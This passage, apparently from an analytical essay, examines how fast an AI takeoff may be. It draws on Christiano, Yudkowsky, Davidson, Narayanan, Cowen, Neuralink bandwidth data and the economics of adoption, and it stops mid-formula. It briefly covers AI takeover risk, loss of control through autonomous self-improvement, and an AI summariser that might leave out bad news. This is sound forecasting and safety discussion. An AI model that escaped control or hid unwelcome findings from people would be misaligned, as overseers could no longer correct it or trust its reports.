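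A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion of this dispute, puts the point more usefully. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at accumulating culture very likely existed. Takeoff speed depends partly on whether AI developers would overlook such a change for years before finding it. With thousands of researchers looking for anything that helps, a long oversight seems less likely, although not impossible.

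Christiano is less troubled by inventions like the Wright Flyer, because few people were working on them and they were worth little at first. When he and Yudkowsky later discussed whether inventors succeed by knowing secrets, Christiano granted that the inventors knew a few things others didn't, but said that making something valuable usually takes many contributions. He similarly attributes the jump in computer Go to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. An industry that has already spent trillions on research should have no such easy gains left. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

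Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about institutions. Yudkowsky thought institutions in the modern economy keep small amounts of cleverness from having much effect. He argued that scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then spend months getting permission to sell it. In his example, a company that could have built a true self-driving car ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano said AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, among other things, and found it hard to believe that every country would refuse to build them.

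He conceded that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing. The ability that had built up unused would then take effect all at once. So his gradual takeoff depends on people adopting AI about as fast as it improves, at least in the laboratories.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Christiano predicted a series of "crappy coding assistants", each slightly better than the last, that would speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened. He guessed that they would bring in under $10 million a year at first and that this would double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much, which made it hard for any result to count against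 him. Progress since then looks more like Christiano's prediction, because coding tools improved with each release and AI now does a growing share of AI research. In mathematics, though, AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in three years. Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and three years isn't slow, even if each step was small.

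### A continuous takeoff of about three years

Davidson's 2023 model puts numbers on this kind of takeoff. It starts from effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which can automate more tasks. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a feedback loop. Automating more tasks brings in more money for the next training run and speeds up the research that makes chips cheaper and algorithms better. Each of these adds effective compute, which makes the next AI more capable.

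The model also assumes that research gets harder as it goes on, which slows progress. A steady rate of improvement therefore needs more and more research effort. People supply the extra effort at first, and AI supplies a rising share over time.

In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all mental tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take four years. With the feedback loops included, the model's median is three years, with effective compute growing more than twentyfold a year on average and without any sudden jumps.

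His own probabilities, for the same stretch and on condition that AGI arrives by 2100, spread widely around that median:

| Time from 20% to 100% of mental tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% |
| 3 months to 1 year | About 15% |
| 1 to 3 years | About 25% |
| 3 to 10 years | About 30% |
| Over 10 years | About 20% |

That makes about a 25% chance of a takeoff in under a year, compared with the 15% he gives if he assumes no sudden jumps. Davidson calls these figures unstable, especially the one for the shortest range. The short ranges get so much weight partly because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all mental work, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already be speeding up. If he measures instead from the earlier point when AI can do a fifth of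 AI research to the point when it can do all of it, the chance of a takeoff in under a year falls to about 10%.

The model can't settle Yudkowsky's objection, because it assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute and so leaves out any threshold that might separate 95% of a mind from a whole one. The 10,000-fold gap is also a judgement. If the real gap were 100-fold, steady growth of tenfold a year would cover it in two years, even without feedback. Still, Davidson gets a takeoff shorter than most parliamentary terms while assuming diminishing returns and no sudden jump.

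### How the prediction stands in December 2026

World output has not doubled over any recent four-year period, but the AI industry is growing much faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months, or more than threefold growth a year. In 2021, Christiano expected roughly this kind of build-up, while Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars of AI investment sounded close to impossible on his own view. But Yudkowsky also expected world output to stay on its old path throughout, and so far it has.

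Christiano himself now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and says it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He said much the same in three public lectures that month, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

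The new forecast from Christiano, the leading gradualist, is less of a reversal than it may seem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he already gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff at the time of the debate. The forecast also fits his old account of AI research fairly well. In 2021 he described a moment when AI makes the whole field twice as fast, followed by further doublings of speed after perhaps six months, three months and so on, which add up to one year. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate looks like that moment, although it covers one company rather than the whole field.

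His economic test is much less likely to be met. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2029, output would have to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028 for the takeoff to count as slow. Nearly half of that period has passed with ordinary growth of about 3.5% a year, so the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028. If superintelligence arrives within a year and transforms production soon afterwards, the takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's definition. It could still count as slow if the need to build factories and obtain permits held output back for years afterwards, but the four-year doubling would then come too late to serve as a warning.

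Weaker AI has come first, as Christiano expected, and it has greatly changed AI research but not yet transformed the wider economy. On Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects slower progress, with AI that year able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

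## The case that institutions set the pace

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2027. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that matters much less than how quickly people and organisations can put AI to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they reject a fast takeoff.

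Their forecast doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who came to agree with them because of GPT-5 had probably misunderstood them, and that, by the same logic, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. This makes their view hard to test with the usual AI news. Testing it requires evidence of what happens between a laboratory result and its everyday use.

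### Four stages, each with its own limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide that process into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Comparing people with and without the tool | The last, hardest part of the job; unreliability |
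| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on methods looks the weakest, since AI's abilities have grown very fast in spite of any crowding.

Reliability is a more serious obstacle. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Narayanan, points out that a 70% success rate can describe two very different AI agents. One always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten, so a firm can hand over those seven. The other fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. Mistakes also do more harm in some jobs than in others. An error in a research summary may only waste a reader's time, but an agent that books the wrong flight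 wastes money.

Early adoption takes time even when everyone has access. A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is only deployment, not adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors are dangerous. Many doctors let AI transcribe their notes, but malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it diagnose patients.

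Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan thinks it has barely begun even in software. Adaptation often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this causes. Factory owners took about forty years to reorganise their factories around electric power.

The stages also feed back into one another. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so better applications depend on people adopting the current ones. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to encounter unusual situations on real roads, and few people want to be test subjects while a car learns from its mistakes. In more dangerous jobs, AI is slower to get the experience that would make it safe to use.

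### What an organisation already knows

Business researchers were studying this kind of delay long before language models. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on the related knowledge the firm already has. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

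A firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities. One employee might follow and understand AI well, but the firm gains little if nobody else knows enough to understand what that person tells them. Cohen and Levinthal add that relying on one such "gatekeeper" works badly when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, because it isn't clear where in the firm new knowledge belongs. They recommend exposing a wide range of staff to outside ideas. But staff also need enough shared knowledge to talk to one another, and a group that shares too much may start to ignore outsiders.

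Learning builds on earlier learning, so a firm that invests too little at the start may be shut out later. A hospital that still keeps paper records can't use an AI that reads digital ones. By the time it has converted its records and trained its staff, other hospitals may be several models ahead. Faster AI progress would then widen the gap between organisations even if all of them were trying to keep up.

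AI might need less preparation than earlier technologies because a manager can ask a model how to use it, though the manager still has to judge whether the answer suits the firm. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also supports Davidson's expectation of a short lag inside AI laboratories, which counts against the view that institutions will slow everything down.

### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects its effects to arrive slowly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He says this would make the world very different in a few decades, although many people wouldn't notice the change from year to year. The effect on the size of the economy is less dramatic, since if growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the extra half point would make the economy about 22%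 larger after forty years than it would have been without AI.

Part of his case is the "cost disease", which is also named after William Baumol and William Bowen. Industries that become more productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve more slowly take up more of it. Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, in a society that always wants equal amounts of both. If AI makes the goods workers ten times as productive, workers move into care until about 9 are making goods and 91 are providing care. Output of each rises by about 82%. Even if goods needed no workers and all 100 people provided care, total output would only double.

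Cowen told Patel in an interview that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy, and that competitors would need perhaps 30 years to replace those that fail to use AI. Governments run schools and many hospitals are non-profit, so his categories overlap and the real share is smaller. Patel objected that the cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. If AI and robots could provide the care in the example above, care would no longer limit growth.

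Cowen replied that the problem is more general. When one input becomes plentiful, the others hold production back more. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he lists energy, regulation, data, human stupidity and sluggish institutions as constraints. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the number of new drugs would depend on how quickly the regulator could approve them. His best example is that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, and nobody thinks this is because too few people are clever enough to supply it.

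The O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, is a stricter form of the same reasoning. In this model, one bad step can ruin a whole product, so the weakest step limits the value of all the others. Economists usually represent this by multiplying the quality of the steps together.

Suppose a product takes five steps to make and sells for $100 if all five go right, but is worthless otherwise. AI takes over four of the steps, and a person still does the fifth.

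| Chance that each of the four steps goes right | Chance that the person's step goes right | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (people, before AI) | 90% | $59 |
| 99% (good AI) | 90% | $86 |
| 100% (perfect AI) | 90% | $90 |
| 99% (good AI) | 99% | $95 |

Good AI adds a lot at first, but making it perfect adds less than $4, while making the person as reliable as the good AI adds almost $9. Cowen thinks people will soon be the weakest step in the settings where AI is supposed to excel. They will often be unable to tell how much better a new model is than the last, so much of its extra intelligence will be wasted when it works with them.

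The same numbers give the firm a reason to replace the person. Once AI can do the fifth step with 99% reliability, replacing the person is worth almost $9 per product. Law, customers or the difficulty of the step might prevent the replacement for a long time, but the O-ring model doesn't predict how long.

Patel's other main objection was that AI can make more AI. Cowen answered that the classical economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had considered a similar process, in which the population grew quickly but returns diminished because land and other things stayed scarce. But Patel pointed out that the world now has billions more people and many more ideas and industries, and Cowen agreed that Malthus and Ricardo had been too pessimistic. The bottlenecks they described were real, and people took generations to get around them, so this history doesn't show that AI would get around its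 own bottlenecks within a few years.

### Waiting for experiments

Some delays come from nature, and no reform would remove them. A drug developer has to wait to see what a treatment does to patients. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, so a laboratory can't cure cancer by computation alone.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a simple model. An investigator chooses one idea at a time and tests it. With probability β the investigator picks out a good idea, and otherwise chooses at random. If a share *r* of the ideas would work, the chance that a test succeeds is

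β + (1 − β)*r*

More intelligence means a higher β, but each test takes as long as before. Suppose one idea in ten would work and every test takes a month. An ordinary investigator with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests and waits about five months on average for a success. A superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and waits just over one month. However rare good ideas become, the superintelligence is at most nine times as fast, because nine is the ratio of the two βs.

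Luuk also simulated a longer series of discoveries. Even an investigator that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one, mostly because each physical test took 100 times as long. Requiring institutional authorisation for 10 of the 100 steps in the digital field cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary investigator from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

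The ninefold limit depends on the βs Luuk chose, and it would be much higher if the human investigator were less able. The model also leaves out much of what a clever investigator would do, such as running hundreds of tests at once or designing one experiment that answers several questions. These methods could save a great deal of time in chemistry or materials science, but would save less in a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

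Physical experiments are therefore a good reason to expect new medicines and machines to arrive more slowly than the intelligence that designs them, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI research, which happens mostly on computers. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields.

### Could companies leave deployment until later?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra disputed the view that institutions set the pace. Cotra agreed that AI would take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious users in medicine, law and other regulated fields would resist adopting it. But Cotra argued that the first explosive consequences could come much earlier, and that people who want to use AI for harm won't wait for a regulator.

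Cotra worries that companies will aim AI mainly at AI research and chip design. They would sell enough to keep investors interested but wouldn't bother to perfect a product like a personal assistant if much better AI would soon make it easy to build. People outside the companies would see fairly modest products for a few years. Then the companies would turn to the rest of the economy with AI far more capable and flexible than anything people had prepared for.

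Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because AI can learn much of what it needs only through deployment. An AI that has never dealt with real clients won't know how client work goes wrong. He also thought companies had already had to put much more effort into products than they wanted.

They therefore disagree largely about transfer, meaning how far skills learned in one setting carry over to another. Cotra suggested that after ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If so, a company could do most of the training in private and deploy the AI only at the end. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against his speed limit.

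They also agreed on several other tests. Narayanan would be most convinced by an AI that learned a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory. Examples of such skills are driving, planning a wedding and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. When Cotra asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, he said it would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general personal assistant that worked well immediately in 2025 or 2026 would also have changed his mind considerably.

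Cotra was looking for a measure of how well AI learns something new from very little data. Narayanan mentioned an experiment in which a model learns an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of one such experiment but found it unsatisfying because it did not test for fluency. Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency was the right standard.

Cotra also proposed letting outsiders see AI companies' own trials of how much AI helps their staff. Narayanan said that if the records showed AI leading teams, handling purchasing and moving large sums of money, this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

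Anthropic has since published a chart of how much of its own research and development AI does. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan welcomed the openness but didn't think the chart implied that an intelligence explosion was close. The chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. Even if AI could do every task that people can specify, he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His view is consistent with his promise to Cotra, since the chart doesn't show AI running teams or budgets across a whole company.

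But his argument about deployment is weaker for AI research than for law or weddings. Even if learning by doing is unavoidable, AI companies can do it in-house. A laboratory that uses its own model every day is already deploying it, and its researchers see the failures and can train the next model on them.

Narayanan has since qualified his position on self-improvement. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In the opening claim of a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity. He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

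He still doubts that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence or suddenly put everyone out of work, since trials, laws and organisations would remain. But in his September 2026 note, he identifies fully autonomous self-improvement as the point at which people could lose collective control over AI. He thinks regulating it is more important and more practical than limiting computing power.

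## The case that people using AI can keep up

Narayanan expects slow institutions to give people decades to adjust to AI. He also expects people to become much more capable as they learn to use it, which could happen even if AI spreads faster than he thinks. Writers who think people can keep up compare people using an AI with the same AI working alone, and they expect the people to continue to do at least as well.

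Anyone can keep pace with AI by letting it do all the work. The stronger claim, that people will keep contributing something themselves, is much older than today's AI.

### A partnership with an end date

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insights and decisions.

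Licklider, a psychologist, kept a record of his working hours. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding data and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours. A faster computer could not have raised that limit, because the other 15% was the thinking itself.

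Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people consider uniquely human. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. The partnership has now lasted about four times as long as his central guess, but he never argued that people could keep up indefinitely.

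Douglas Engelbart, whose team later demonstrated the mouse, wanted to improve people's side of the partnership. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treated a person's ability as the product of a system that includes language, tools, methods and training. To show how much a tool affects people's thinking, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. If everyone had always written that way, people would have written less and organised their ideas differently.

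Engelbart used "augmentation" to mean helping people understand and solve complex problems. Success could mean understanding a problem faster, finding a better solution, or solving a problem that had been too hard for anyone. He proposed starting with computer programmers, because the tools they made would help them make the next tools. This is a version of Good's feedback loop that keeps people in it. Programmers at AI laboratories now do something similar when they use AI to build better AI. But each round improves the AI directly, while the programmers improve only if they learn something or find new ways to use the AI.

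### Building AI for joint research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that laboratories stop aiming for AI that improves itself and instead build AI that does research together with people. This approach, which they call "co-improvement", is meant to improve both people and AI. They call the result "co-superintelligence", in which AI has raised people's abilities and knowledge far beyond today's.

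Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement would be faster because major advances in AI have usually combined new data with new methods, and researchers went down many dead ends before finding the right combination. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, needed both a new design and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They conclude that anything that helps researchers search for such combinations will bring the next advance sooner. They also say AI became good at coding because developers put a lot of effort into teaching it to code, and they expect similar effort to make it a good research partner.

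They also think it would be safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. An AI left to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignores what people need.

Weston and Foerster ask developers to create benchmarks for how well AI collaborates on research, then collect training data and develop methods that raise the scores. They want the benchmarks to cover the whole research process, including choosing a problem, designing and running experiments, and working out why something failed. The benchmarks should also cover safety work, such as jointly writing the principles a model is supposed to follow. Weston and Foerster want AI to improve the quality of research, in contrast to systems that produce whole papers automatically.

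Such a benchmark could be misleading unless developers also test the AI alone. Suppose teams of people and AI solve 60 out of 100 research problems with this year's model and 90 with next year's, while the AI alone solves 40 and then 90. The teams' score rises even though people go from adding 20 solved problems to adding none. Co-improvement is also supposed to increase people's understanding, so developers would have to test people without AI, for example by asking researchers to explain why a method worked and predict what would happen if they changed it.

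The argument about speed is getting weaker. It depends on AI being too immature to improve itself, and since Weston and Foerster wrote, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision has passed a quarter. Once people slow the work down, a laboratory will move faster by removing them. The argument about safety would still apply, but it would take an agreement or law to stop laboratories from removing people to gain speed.

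Weston and Foerster expect AI to far surpass people on every measure in the long run. They also expect successful co-improvement to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they want people to remain a "necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all decisions. These views are consistent only if people are necessary because they keep the authority to decide, since an AI that is better at every task wouldn't need their help.

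### Narayanan's wager

Narayanan also used the term "co-superintelligence" to describe the future he hopes for, at the end of his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the version that AI as Normal Technology published, he says the jobs of the future will be radically different and people will have to adapt a great deal.

Narayanan presents this as a choice each person has to make now. Someone who believes AI will soon replace everything people do might try to get rich before their skills become worthless. Someone who believes AI will amplify people should build skills that complement it, along with judgement and taste. Narayanan warns that if AI does amplify people, those who chose money will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build skills. But someone who chooses skills could spend five years building ones that AI then makes worthless,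 and have less money as well. So the wager mostly appeals to people who already think amplification is likely.

The most useful part of his work for developers is about evaluation. His team at Princeton tries to measure what an AI agent needs besides capability before people can use it in real work. One such need is reliability, because a person working with an agent that fails at random may contribute little beyond checking its work.

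Narayanan also wants AI researchers to set clear boundaries around their own work. He expects an even stronger political backlash against AI if they simply accept that AI will do much of that work. But a boundary can protect a person's job even if an AI would do it better, so it wouldn't show that people had kept pace.

### Musk's bandwidth problem

Elon Musk thinks people could keep up better if they had a faster connection to their computers. He has said that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. He has also said that his company Neuralink's long-term purpose is to connect brains to computers so closely that people can live in symbiosis with AI.

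Engineers measure such connections in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicts rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. It records activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals into commands. By January 2026, 21 people had received the implant. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), people without disabilities use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 within his first week.

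*Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) reports that Neuralink has since announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, set by one of its participants. Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which helped its software cope with signals that drift over time. Some users now needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. This makes the implant much more convenient, but the record is still only about a ninth of the first rate Musk predicted.

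Implants that decode speech have also improved. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a person with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used an implant independently every day for two years and was able to work full time. In September, Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had chatted with her grandchildren by phone in her own words.

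According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of such implants, software can now decode words from brain signals at close to the speed of natural speech under constrained conditions, although the signals can get worse over months or years. These results bring people who can't move or speak close to what healthy people can already do, but Musk's plan requires going far beyond that.

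Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. That figure measures the interface, which can carry more than a person has to send. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states software can recognise in them, and the messages a person chooses to express. Adding electrodes directly increases the signals recorded, but may add much less to what the person expresses.

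### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that a person has about 10 bits of information to send each second.

The first example is an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. Differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

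Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Identifying one arrangement among all possible ones takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second without having to move quickly. He then solved it in about seven seconds. If his hands had been the main limit, studying the cube should have taken far less time than solving it.

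Other tasks give broadly similar rates:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft, a fast strategy game | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is therefore a round figure for a range of about 5 to 50. Even 50 is far below the million bits per second that Musk hopes for. Someone who made choices at 10 bits per second would use 1/100,000 of that connection's capacity.

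Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Musk's plan "the Musk illusion". People have one thought at a time, but because their thought in the next second could be any of about a thousand, it feels as if all of them were there at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record is very close to that prediction, though moving a cursor is only one task and laboratories measure it in different ways. If a participant reached 100 bits per second through their own choices, without software guessing the rest, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

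Bostrom made a similar objection in *Superintelligence*, mostly about getting information into the brain. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Extracting meaning is the slow step, so a faster connection would barely speed up thinking unless people also upgraded the parts of the brain that do this, which means nearly all of it. Bostrom concluded that people would need an artificial brain, which wouldn't have to be inside a skull.

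### Replies to the speed limit

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Keeping up with AI in research or management depends mostly on conscious work.

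Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, also accepts the slow rate. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wanted to do. He argues that implants still need to record in detail, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people want more than efficiency. A paralysed person may want to feel in control of a robotic arm, even if a spoken command would get a drink poured sooner. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they don't show that implants would help people keep pace with AI.

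Implants could also carry something other than words. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), Vikash Gilja of the University of California, San Diego, suggests that Musk imagines sending a mental picture straight from one brain to another. An engineer might then show a colleague a design that would take an hour to describe. The colleague would still have to understand it, but a picture might make that easier.

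Jiang raises the most serious doubt about the estimate. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and ordinary tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang considers this an open question but doubts that such a stream could be many times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. Software can save time by predicting what a person wants to say, but the person eventually has to confirm that the prediction is right, and the speed of confirming becomes the new limit.

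Implants may not be a shortcut to new skills either. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and senses, which differ from the first pianist's. Stimulating the brain might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise.

People can also accomplish much with very few bits. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's knowledge, and the head of a large company can direct thousands of people with a few pages of instructions. A person might direct thousands of AIs the same way, without a faster connection.

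The harder part would be judging the AIs' results. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours. If a team of AIs wrote 120 million words of results a day, that person could read one word in a thousand. AI could summarise the rest, and better summaries would let the same person direct more work. But the AI would then decide what the person needed to know, and the person would have to trust it to include the bad news.

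### What people would still have to add

People can keep up only if they have a useful role that lasts. The role most likely to last is Licklider's first one, setting goals, because only people can say what they want. But that role can be very small. Telling an AI which disease to work on first takes a few seconds, and after that the speed of the work might depend entirely on the AI. People could stay in charge this way without keeping pace in ability. To keep pace, they would have to go on improving the work itself, as people who teamed up with chess computers did for some years.

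For people to keep up, their output with AI would also have to grow as fast as the output of AI alone. Suppose people using AI produce 200 units of work a year and AI alone produces 100. If the first figure doubles every year and the second triples, after two years people using AI produce 800 units and AI alone produces 900. People using AI are then four times as productive as before, but AI would produce more without them.

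The lead could last if people's contribution grew along with the AI's. A researcher who chooses projects well might double the value of an AI's work, whether the AI does 100 units of it or 900. That advantage would last as long as the AI was worse at choosing projects. In AI research, that may not be long. Lifland and colleagues extended AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line, which gave a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027.

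## Why a fast takeoff and a failure to absorb AI are linked

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually predict that most people won't make much use of AI before it surpasses them. Forecasts of a gradual takeoff predict that people will have put AI to work almost everywhere by then. This pattern has four separate explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that one causes the other. First, Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff already includes widespread use. Second, a year's delay in adopting AI leaves people further behind when AI improves faster. Third, human participation slows AI research, so a laboratory speeds up when it removes people from the work. Fourth, when people don't use what AI can do, they have little warning of what is coming.

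### The definition already assumes adoption

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and the four-year doubling can't happen until people put AI to work. Two worlds with the same AI could therefore have different takeoffs. Suppose that in both, the AI of 2030 could double world output in four years if everyone used it fully. Superintelligence then arrives in 2034 and doubles output within a year. In one world, firms and governments use the earlier AI as much as they can, output doubles by 2034, and the takeoff is slow. In the other, they barely use it, output grows by 13% over the four years, and the takeoff is fast.

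So anyone who predicts poor absorption is also predicting a fast takeoff by this test, whatever they think about AI itself. Bostrom's measure, the clock time from human level to superintelligence, would be the same in both worlds. Cotra tracks physical technology partly because it better shows how a takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. But physical technology barely changes if nobody builds what AI designs, so her measure also partly depends on adoption.

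### A fixed lag costs more when AI improves faster

Some simple arithmetic shows why speed makes it harder to keep up. Suppose the value of what AI can produce alone doubles every *d* months. People use AI that is *L* months old, and their judgement multiplies its value by *k*, so a *k* of 2 means they double what that AI would produce without them. The newest AI working alone then exceeds people with AI by a factor of

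2^(*L*/*d*) ÷ *k*

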